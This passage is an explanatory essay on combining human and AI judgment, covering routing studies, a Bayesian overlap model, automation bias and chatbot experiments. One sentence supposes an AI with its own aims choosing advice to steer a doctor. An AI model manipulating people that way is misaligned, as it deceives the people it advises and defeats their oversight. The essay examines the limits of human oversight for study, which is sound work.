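If people are bad at deciding when to trust the AI, software might make that choice for them. *Routing*, also called deferral, sends each case to the AI or a person, whichever is more likely to get it right, so neither has to consider the other's answer.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, as did OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and both reported how confident they were. The researchers used part of the data to set rules such as "use the person's answer when the AI's confidence falls below this level". They tested the rules on 952 other questions:

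| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.9% |
| Best routing rule | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four more right answers out of 952. An experiment of this size had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is indistinguishable from no gain.

The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have added only about nine percentage points to accuracy. The router could not identify those questions because GPT-5-mini's confidence was often about as high when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

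Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's top two answers to the questions on which it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, followed this with a larger test in October. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about matters such as whether an AI system was lying or a household robot should refuse an instruction. The AI systems were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. This time people and AI were almost level, at 62.5% for the most common answer among three people and 65.3% for Sonnet. They often failed on different questions, as these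 figures per 1,000 questions show:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 498 | 127 |
| **People wrong** | 155 | 220 |

A perfect router would score 78.0%, missing only the 220 questions that both the people and Sonnet got wrong. People could add up to 127 correct answers to Sonnet's (top right). A hospital or company that always preferred the people's answers would lose the 155 that only Sonnet got right (bottom left).

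Actual routers captured almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better single source. A few combinations helped. For example, pairing Sonnet with unaided people raised accuracy on the test questions from 67.0% to 68.0%.

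The robot questions show one reason for the failure. A router that relies on the AI's confidence cannot catch errors the AI makes with high confidence. Shi and colleagues measured Sonnet's confidence by asking it each question five times and counting how often it gave the same answer. On 39 unsafe tasks, people would have corrected Sonnet, but it had given the same wrong answer all five times, so the router kept that answer.

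Seeing Sonnet's suggestions made people less likely to correct its errors. Sonnet got 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Unaided people answered 127 of those correctly, but people who saw three possible answers from Sonnet answered only about 71 correctly. The aided group did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. Overall accuracy alone therefore doesn't show the large drop in corrected errors.

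Shi and colleagues did not show that they assigned people to the two conditions at random. On two of the eight datasets, Sonnet could also search the web when tested alone but not when assisting people. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but a second form of assistance, in which Gemini broke each question into parts, produced a similar drop.

A second AI system would not have been a good substitute for the people. Perfect routing between Sonnet and Gemini would have reached 74.9% on the test questions, compared with 78% to 79% for either model paired with people. The two models shared more errors with each other than with people, in line with Hill's warning that different AI systems may inherit the same framing.

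### What newer models change

These experiments tested older models than those now available. GPT-4o is two generations older than GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that Vaccaro and colleagues used to read papers for their 2026 analysis. GPT-5-mini was the small version of the generation in between, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash have since been replaced by considerably stronger models. People have not changed in the same way, so more tasks will have moved into the group where the AI is better alone. On those tasks, a person's involvement has tended to reduce accuracy.

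A more accurate AI also leaves people less to correct. GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of one set of short factual questions right, so a perfect partner could have added at most 1.7 percentage points. Xu and colleagues left that set out of their routing test for this reason. Shi and colleagues included only datasets on which a trial model scored below 70%, so they rejected one about finding hidden backdoors in code, on which the model scored 95.8%. Both groups needed tasks on which AI still fails, so their results probably overstate how much people could add on tasks that AI already does well.

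Most participants, however, were not experts in the subjects they judged. Xu and colleagues recruited members of the public and expect that specialists might do better on questions that require professional knowledge. Newer models could also signal doubt better, which would make routing easier, but none of the routing tests described here used a model recent enough to show whether they do.

Average accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Suppose an AI system makes 5 errors in 100 cases, one of which is a missed heart attack. A doctor using the system makes 7 errors, all of them unnecessary overnight stays. The AI is more accurate, but most hospitals would prefer the doctor. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail, where it can be worth keeping a person who lowers the average score but prevents a rare disaster. To know whether its doctors prevent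 such disasters, a hospital would have to count serious errors separately, over enough cases for rare ones to appear.

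## When does a formal model favour assisting, and when automating?

Whether a person and an AI together outperform either alone depends on more than their accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical model that also includes how much of the AI's information the person already has, and whether the person allows for that overlap when combining the AI's answer with their own.

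### Precision and overlap

Suppose a doctor has to predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and the hospital scores predictions by their squared error. The doctor can use the average stay for similar patients, a personal estimate made after examining this patient, and an AI system's estimate.

In the model, each source has a *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. An estimate that typically misses by one day has a precision of 1, and one that typically misses by half a day has a precision of 4. The precision of the average stay is τ<sub>0</sub>, that of the doctor's own estimate is τ<sub>H</sub>, and that of the AI's estimate is τ<sub>A</sub>.

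When sources err independently, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision. The precisions then add up, and the expected squared error, or *loss*, is 1 divided by their sum:

- Doctor alone: 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)
- AI alone: 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>)

If τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> are both 1, the doctor's loss is 0.50. An AI system with a precision of 2 has a loss of 0.33.

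However, the doctor and the AI may both rely on the same blood test, so their errors are rarely independent. Amin and colleagues model the evidence about a patient as many small, equally informative clues. The doctor and the AI each have some of these clues and average them to form an estimate. *Information overlap*, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. If each clue adds 0.01 to precision, a doctor with a precision of 1 has 100 clues and an AI with a precision of 2 has 200. If the doctor also has 40 of those 200, λ is 0.2.

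Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends more on the kind of work than on the AI model. A better system finds more clues in the same records, but if it finds them more or less at random, the share the doctor already has stays about the same. The overlap changes if the system gains a new source, such as a bedside camera, or if doctors change what they look at.

### Counting the same evidence twice

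In one example, a disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%, which could justify a treatment that neither flag would justify alone.

Now suppose that both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, so they always appear together. The second flag adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes it as independent confirmation will put the chance at 83.1% and may treat a healthy patient.

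That mistake is *correlation neglect*, treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence. In the model, the doctor knows exactly how precise the AI is and gives its estimate the weight it would deserve as a separate source. The shared clues therefore count twice. The loss of a doctor who uses the AI in this way is

1/T + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/T², where T = τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>.

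The first term is the loss there would be if the sources were independent. The second arises because, when the doctor and the AI share a misleading clue, it pushes both estimates in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel. The second term is zero when their clues don't overlap.

In the table, τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> are both 1. The last column gives the loss of a perfect user, who sees the same two estimates but knows how much they overlap and weights them accordingly.

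| Overlap | AI precision | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Perfect user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.198 |
| 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |

In the first row, T is 4, so the doctor with AI has a loss of 1/4 + (2 × 0.2 × 2)/16 = 0.30. This is complementarity because the loss is lower than the loss of either alone.

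In the second row the AI is twice as precise, and the hospital would do slightly better to let it decide. The doctor could still add something, since a perfect user would reach 0.198 against the AI's 0.200, but double counting loses more than this small gain.

In the third row the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the doctor has already seen. Its advice makes the doctor slightly worse.

Amin and colleagues prove that the benefit of advice always equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it. The result holds for squared error and a family of similar measures, and for any kind of misuse. In the third row, the value of the new information is 0.017 (0.500 − 0.483) and the penalty is 0.024 (0.507 − 0.483). In the first row, the value is 0.205 and the penalty is only 0.005.

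Testing the AI alone won't reveal either number. An AI can score higher by getting better at reading evidence that doctors already read well, but this does little to help a doctor who uses it.

### Where assistance stops paying

Setting the losses equal to one another gives the points at which the best arrangement changes. Advice improves on the doctor alone when

τ<sub>A</sub> > (2λ − 1)(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>).

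If less than half of the AI's information is old news to the doctor, the right-hand side is negative and even very weak advice helps. Above one half, the AI has to reach a minimum precision first. The AI alone beats the doctor with AI when

2λτ<sub>A</sub>(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>) > τ<sub>H</sub>T.

With τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> at 1, the best arrangement for each level of AI precision is:

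| Overlap | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | Below 3.11 | Above 3.11 |
| 0.67 | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| More than 0.75 | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap is high, the hospital should switch directly from the doctor to the AI as soon as the AI is more precise. At an overlap of 0.67, assistance is best for a short period.

The second inequality also shows why automation tends to become the better choice as the AI improves. The left-hand side grows with the square of τ<sub>A</sub>, and the right-hand side only in proportion to it. At an overlap of 0.2, an AI system with 200 clues shares 40 of the doctor's 100, which leaves 60 that only the doctor has. With 400 clues it shares 80, which leaves 20. The doctor then has less to add, and more of the doctor's knowledge is counted twice. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation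 is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people go on using it in the same way. A perfect user would never do worse than the AI alone, so in this model the case for automation comes entirely from people's misuse of advice.

"Unavoidable" is too strong, though, even within the model. Suppose the AI can only ever access 250 clues, because the rest depend on things nobody records, such as how the patient looks when getting out of bed. If the doctor has 50 of those 250, the overlap is again 0.2, but the AI's precision stops at 2.5, below the threshold of 3.11. At that point the doctor with AI has a loss of 0.27, compared with 0.29 for the AI alone. Whether automation wins depends on how much the doctor knows that the AI cannot find out, as well as on the doctor's habits.

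The hospital could also change the advice by using an AI trained to predict what people miss, as Amin and colleagues suggest. The AI with 400 clues had a loss of 0.200 on its own, compared with 0.211 for the doctor using it. If it reported only on the 320 clues that the doctor lacks, the doctor's loss would fall to 1/(1 + 1 + 3.2) = 0.192, which is better than the AI alone. The doctor could go on treating the advice as independent, and would be correct to do so. But a developer would need a record of what doctors already take into account, which is harder to collect than a record of their patients' outcomes.

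### Do people neglect overlap?

The best evidence on how professionals use AI predictions comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their average accuracy.

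The average hid both gains and losses, because predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. A person who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse by seeing more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the error that best explained the pattern. In the model that fitted best, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

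They also gave the AI too little weight, 0.26 on a scale where 1 is full weight, compared with 0.88 for their own reading. The doctor in Amin and colleagues' model does not make this second mistake. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting good advice wastes some of its value but can't by itself make decisions worse, so the harm must come from neglecting the overlap.

A larger experiment casts some doubt on this explanation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans how likely it was that a person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI recommendation and let them revise their answer. Across 60,252 answers, people moved most when the recommendation contradicted a strong belief and hardly at all when it agreed with one. Once they put the chance at about 62% or more, a recommendation of "over 21" did not make them any surer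 on average, although it would have if they had double-counted evidence. Two other rules for revising beliefs predicted the answers better than the type of model that Agarwal and colleagues used, with or without neglect of overlap. The participants were members of the public guessing ages, not radiologists, and the study did not set out to identify the psychological cause. But thresholds such as 3.11 depend on exactly how people combine advice with their own view, so they are only illustrative and hospitals should not use them as settings.

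People's habits also change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracks radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all. The fall in rejections might mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or only that they had started deferring to it. Amin and colleagues' model can't represent either change, because its doctor's behaviour is fixed. Their paper lists learning over repeated use as a subject for future work.

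### Giving each case to one or the other

If people are bad at combining AI advice with their own judgment, a hospital can route most cases to either a person or the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign X-rays, using the radiologists' actual performance and a cost of $10 per reading. When a missed diagnosis is very harmful, the best assignment involves a radiologist in 51% of cases, usually without showing them the AI's prediction, and leaves the rest to the AI.

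The simplest router passes a case to a person whenever the AI is unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this ignores how well the person would do on those cases. In their example, an AI system is bad at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. It would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the AI should answer. The paper proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the AI to take the person's strengths and weaknesses into account.

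Tests of the method used records of criminal defendants and of patients, with computer simulations as the human decision-makers. In one test, the simulated decision-maker had information that the AI lacked but was erratic with some groups of people, so it was less accurate than the AI overall. Dividing the cases between the two still gave the best results. However, the simulations' weaknesses followed a simpler pattern than a real judge's or doctor's might.

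In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) worked out that the ideal rule is to hand a case to the person when the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right. If the AI is 80% likely to be right about a scan and the doctor 85%, the scan goes to the doctor. If the AI is 60% likely to be right and the doctor 55%, the AI keeps the scan, although it is much less sure than in the first case.

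Mozannar and Sontag show that training the AI first, and only then comparing its chance of being right with a person's, can waste the AI's capacity, because a limited system does better if it concentrates on the cases it will keep. They trained the AI and the rule for handing over cases together, and tested them on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with human answers simulated from labels that real people had given. The simulated people alone were right 95.2% of the time, comparing separately trained confidence scores gave 95.1%, and joint training gave 96.3%. This gain is clearer than the gain from routing in the question-answering experiments, but the task has a great many labelled examples.

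Routing also affects how much time a person has for each case. Suppose a doctor has eight hours to check 400 scans, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If an AI system decides 360 and the doctor checks only the other 40, the doctor has 12 minutes for each. Overload supports delegation most directly in cases like this, where handing over most of the decisions lets the doctor make the rest properly.

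It works only if the 40 scans contain the AI's mistakes. Suppose that the AI alone would get 20 of the 400 wrong, and that the doctor, with 12 minutes for each, gets 4 of the 40 wrong:

| How the hospital picks the 40 scans | AI errors left in the other 360 | Doctor's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A router that catches 16 of the 20 errors | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| At random, which catches 2 | 18 | 4 | 22 |

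Total errors fall from 20 under full automation to 8 with the good router, but rise to 22 if the scans are chosen at random, despite the doctor's extra time. Passing on the 40 scans reduces errors only if the AI would have made more errors on them than the doctor does, and scans that are hard for the AI may be hard for the doctor too. We therefore learn little from the rate at which an AI system passes on cases. *READY or Not* (2026), on the use of AI agents in companies, also objects that this rate leaves out what happens to the cases afterwards.

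Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, measured both effects on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on 4%. Sending some images to the algorithm and concentrating the doctors' effort on the others reduced errors to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from the algorithm's errors being limited to some of the images. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by how much better they expected the algorithm to do than the doctors, it made no errors on the top 44%.

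The researchers found where that error-free group ended by checking the answers, which a clinic could do only for past patients. The extra effort came from having more doctors look at each image, so the study supports second opinions more directly than it supports giving one doctor 12 minutes instead of 72 seconds.

A person's accuracy may also fall as the day goes on. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets it vary with the number of cases the person has already handled. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats passing on a case as less worthwhile when others are already waiting. In both, whether a scan should go to the doctor depends on the doctor's workload as well as on the scan.

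### Why two good probabilities are not enough

A router needs to know who is more likely to be right, but asking a hospital's doctor and AI how sure they are can fail even if both give excellent answers, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

Peng and colleagues assume that the doctor and the AI are each *calibrated*, meaning that of all the patients to whom the doctor gives an 80% chance of having a disease, 80% have it, and the same holds for every other percentage and for the AI. A fixed rule then turns the two percentages into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them or following whoever is more confident. They prove that no rule can be guaranteed to be at least as accurate as even the worse of the two alone, unless it essentially always follows the doctor or essentially always follows the AI.

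A small invented example shows how a sensible rule goes wrong. Forty patients fall into three groups:

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Number who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 20 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 4 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 4 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 30 patients an 80% chance of having the disease, and 24 of them have it. The doctor gives the other 10 a 40% chance, and 4 of them have it. The AI's record is identical. Each alone classifies 30 of the 40 patients correctly.

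If the hospital follows whichever of the two is more confident, it answers yes for every patient, because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is. That gets only 28 patients right, fewer than either party gets right alone. Averaging the percentages has the same result. The 80% is accurate across all the patients who receive it, but not across those on whom the other party disagrees, who are the patients the hospital needs a rule for.

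Past records of the doctor's estimate, the AI's estimate and the outcome would solve the problem by showing that patients usually turn out healthy when the two disagree. Answering no in those cases gets 32 of the 40 right, better than either alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees require either this kind of joint record or some assurance that the two judge independently. A hospital can rarely have that assurance when the doctor and the AI read the same chart. *Learning to defer* uses joint records. These are hard to collect if a hospital introduces AI advice from the first day, because it will never see what its doctors would have decided without the advice.

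The theorem allows one exception, which is that following the second party is always safe if it is calibrated and completely certain. Being 95% sure is not enough. A hospital could therefore let the AI decide and have a pharmacist overrule it only when the patient has a documented allergy to the drug, or let the doctor decide and have the AI catch impossible doses.

The result is about guarantees, so it does not mean that combining judgments usually fails. It covers yes-or-no decisions in which every error counts the same. But real systems do not seem to meet the conditions for improvement by chance. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on a range of forecasting tasks, current models' errors do not relate to people's errors in the way needed for the combination to improve decisions, and that changing the models' instructions helped little.

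### What the models leave out

All of these models assume that the doctor, the hospital and the AI share one measure of a good decision, and that the AI reports its best estimate. An AI with aims of its own could choose its advice to steer the doctor, and none of the formulas would apply.

Amin and colleagues also assign no cost to the doctor's time, so in their model a perfect user never does worse than the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues included that cost and found that, even if radiologists used AI perfectly and a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI should handle 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would only agree with it.

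Amin and colleagues' formulas also don't account for who answers to the patient for a mistake. Raghu and colleagues partly address this by letting a planner give an algorithm's errors more weight than a doctor's. However large that extra weight is, the planner still automates some cases if there is a group of cases on which the algorithm makes no errors.

The model also treats skill as fixed. Suppose that years of relying on the AI halved the doctor's clues, from 100 to 50, and halved their overlap with the AI's. In the first example, the doctor's loss with the AI would rise only from 0.30 to 0.32, which the hospital might not notice. Without the AI, the loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.67, and the hospital would discover this when the system failed.

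The model also assumes that the AI's precision is fixed and known. Take the case in which automation had the lower loss, 0.200 against 0.211, and suppose that a new type of patient cuts the AI's precision from 4 to 1 without anyone noticing. If the hospital has automated the decision and still gives the AI's estimate its old weight, the loss rises to 0.68. A doctor who uses the AI and trusts it as much as before has a loss of about 0.54, because the doctor's own estimate still carries some weight. Keeping the doctor therefore adds 0.011 to the loss when the AI performs normally and reduces it by about 0.14 when the AI has deteriorated unnoticed, so it lowers the average loss if the AI has deteriorated in more than about 8% of cases. The reduction would be larger if the doctor noticed that something was wrong.

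## Can a person left in charge catch the AI's mistakes?

A doctor who still judges each case limits the damage when an AI system gets worse, and limits it further if they notice the problem. In many organisations, a person must approve an AI system's recommendations, and managers expect that person to stop the bad ones. Psychologists were studying people who supervise machines decades before today's AI systems existed. They found that people often miss the errors they are there to catch, and that a more reliable machine can be harder to supervise.

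### Complacency and bias

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. *Automation bias* means following an automated cue, or the lack of one, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. A pharmacist who stops checking the doses that software proposes is complacent. A pharmacist shows automation bias by approving a dose because the software proposed it, even though the patient's weight on the same screen makes it far too high. The two are hard to separate in practice, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the terms interchangeably.

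In studies of airline pilots, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong cue, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no cue came. In an error of omission, for example, a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its planned altitude because the autopilot gives no alert, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

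The best-known error of commission comes from a 1992 flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* One engine caught fire, and an automated checklist called for shutting down the other. Although cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

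Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when a person doesn't look at contrary evidence that is easily available, and strong when the person sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. One of their examples is the US Army's Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq war. Its operators followed its classification of aircraft as threats although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The system fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. A clearer display might help someone who hasn't looked at the evidence, but these operators already had reason to doubt the system.

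Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude people who had no reasonable chance to check. If a hospital gives a doctor five seconds to check the AI's reading of each scan, and the doctor approves a wrong one, the workload is at fault. This matters for the argument from overload, which concerns people who are short of time by definition.

### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An emergency doctor is in this position all day, and may attend to the next patient instead of checking a risk score that has been right all week.

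Automation bias can occur even when a person has only one task. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that linked it to mental load, particularly to how hard the machine's output is to check. The review also found that accuracy can worsen the bias, because people stop examining the output of a system they consider highly reliable.

When an AI system rarely makes mistakes, the people checking it also rarely see it fail. Suppose it gets one scan in 100 wrong. A doctor who carefully checks its first 100 answers has a 37% chance of finding no errors, and may begin to doubt that checking is worth the time.

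The doctor would sometimes be right to stop checking every scan. Suppose a check takes $10 of the doctor's time and catches any error, and an uncaught error costs $5,000. If the AI makes one error in 100 scans, each check prevents an average loss of $50, so the doctor should check every scan. If a new version makes one error in 1,000, each check prevents an average loss of only $5, which is less than the check costs, so the doctor can sensibly stop checking every scan. Nobody can call a person complacent without knowing how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do. The radiologists came to reject fewer of the AI's blood-clot flags, but that alone doesn't show they were complacent.

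Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose the AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. A doctor reviews all of them, corrects 8 of the 10 errors, and mistakenly overrules 5% of the 990 right answers, or about 50. The number of errors rises from 10 to about 52. The review reduces errors only if the doctor overrules fewer than 8 of the 990 right answers, which is less than 1%. This limit gets stricter as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly overrule.

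Experience offers only limited protection. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong advice made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were most likely to follow it. Among the pilots Mosier studied, by contrast, the more experienced made more errors of omission.

### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described engineers who see human operators as unreliable and try to replace them with machines. The engineers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

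Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill that monitoring it does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent months watching the controller may have lost this skill. By the time that person steps in, something has usually gone wrong, so the task is harder than normal. If the readings then swing about, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is failing or the last adjustment was bad.

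Knowledge fades too, since people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand. The next generation of supervisors would never have run a plant by hand.

Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A person who must take over suddenly can't prepare this way. If an AI system called a doctor in to a deteriorating patient, the doctor would be in much the same position and would also have a long chart to read.

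Research on vigilance has shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. Plants also made operators write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Language models often fail without an obvious sign, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one.

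Bainbridge's most fundamental objection is that if a company installs a computer because people's judgment is not good enough for a task, it cannot rely on the same judgment to identify the computer's wrong decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. At most, the operator can judge whether a decision looks acceptable overall.

The same overload that justifies using an AI also makes the AI harder to supervise, even for people with excellent judgment. A doctor who uses an AI summary because there is no time to read the chart also has no time to check the summary against the chart.

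How hard a mistake is to catch depends on the kind of error. If an AI summary of a patient's chart lists a penicillin allergy with a page number, the doctor can confirm it in seconds. If the summary mentions no allergies, the doctor would have to search the entire chart to confirm that it records none. Doctors can therefore catch many false statements quickly but few omissions, and overloaded doctors use summaries precisely so that they don't have to search the chart.

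Bainbridge's argument concerns plants that run continuously, where an operator has to follow a changing process, so some of it applies less to a radiologist who reads one scan after another. It is also strongest for machines that almost never need help, because operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, whose operators rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

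The argument also applies to routing. Bainbridge wrote that automation can make the hard parts of a person's job harder by "taking away the easy parts of his task." The scans that a router leaves to the doctor are likely to be difficult, and the doctor no longer sees the ordinary scans that make an odd one stand out.

### What people do when a chatbot is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people treat a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

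In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone. Another 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Access raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points on puzzles where the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 where it was wrong. It also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

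Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. People were more likely to follow wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Hurried users with a correct chatbot therefore did much better than people who worked alone with no limit (71% compared with 47%), although the comparison is imperfect because participants chose whether to use the chatbot.

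In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid about half of 450 participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants overruled 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Even so, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so the experiment does not show which helped.

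People corrected the chatbot's mistakes more often when they had incentives and feedback, and less often under time pressure. Across all the experiments, people who consulted a wrong chatbot overruled it and reached the right answer 20% of the time. The rate was 37% with incentives and feedback, and 6% with a 30-second limit. Under that limit, many of those who rejected the chatbot's answer then gave a wrong answer of their own.

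### When deference pays

Following the chatbot so readily may look foolish, but it depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose the gain of 25 points and the loss of 15 stayed the same however reliable the chatbot was, and call the share of right answers *p*. Access then raises average accuracy when

25*p* > 15(1 − *p*), or *p* > 15/40 = 37.5%.

A chatbot that is right only 40% of the time would therefore raise people's average score. The break-even point is low because these puzzles are hard for people, so a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered their scores less than a right one raised them.

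Where people do better alone, the AI has to be better too. The same calculation with unrounded figures gives these results:

| Group | Accuracy without AI | With AI, when it was right | With AI, when it was wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

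Incentives and feedback made people better at overruling the chatbot but improved their unaided answers even more. As a result, a chatbot that was right only half the time would have lowered their score. The third experiment's figures for people working without AI are less certain than the others, because each participant answered only one puzzle that way.

Most current systems are far above these thresholds on most tasks, so using them is usually reasonable, but people will still miss some of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 puzzles, and people respond as they did in the first experiment. They would make about 330 errors overall, compared with 542 without the AI. But on the 100 puzzles the AI got wrong, they would make about 69 errors, compared with 54 if they had never seen its answers.

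In this example the AI alone would make only 100 errors, so someone who cared only about the score would accept every answer. But the effects would probably not stay constant. People who rarely saw the chatbot fail might consult it more and check it less, which would increase both the gain when it was right and the loss when it was wrong.

Puzzles like these are also an unusual test, because Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people already find tempting, and the participants had no professional responsibility for the result and each took part only once. GPT-4o's age matters less here because the researchers controlled when it was wrong.

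### Would a human adviser have done the same harm?

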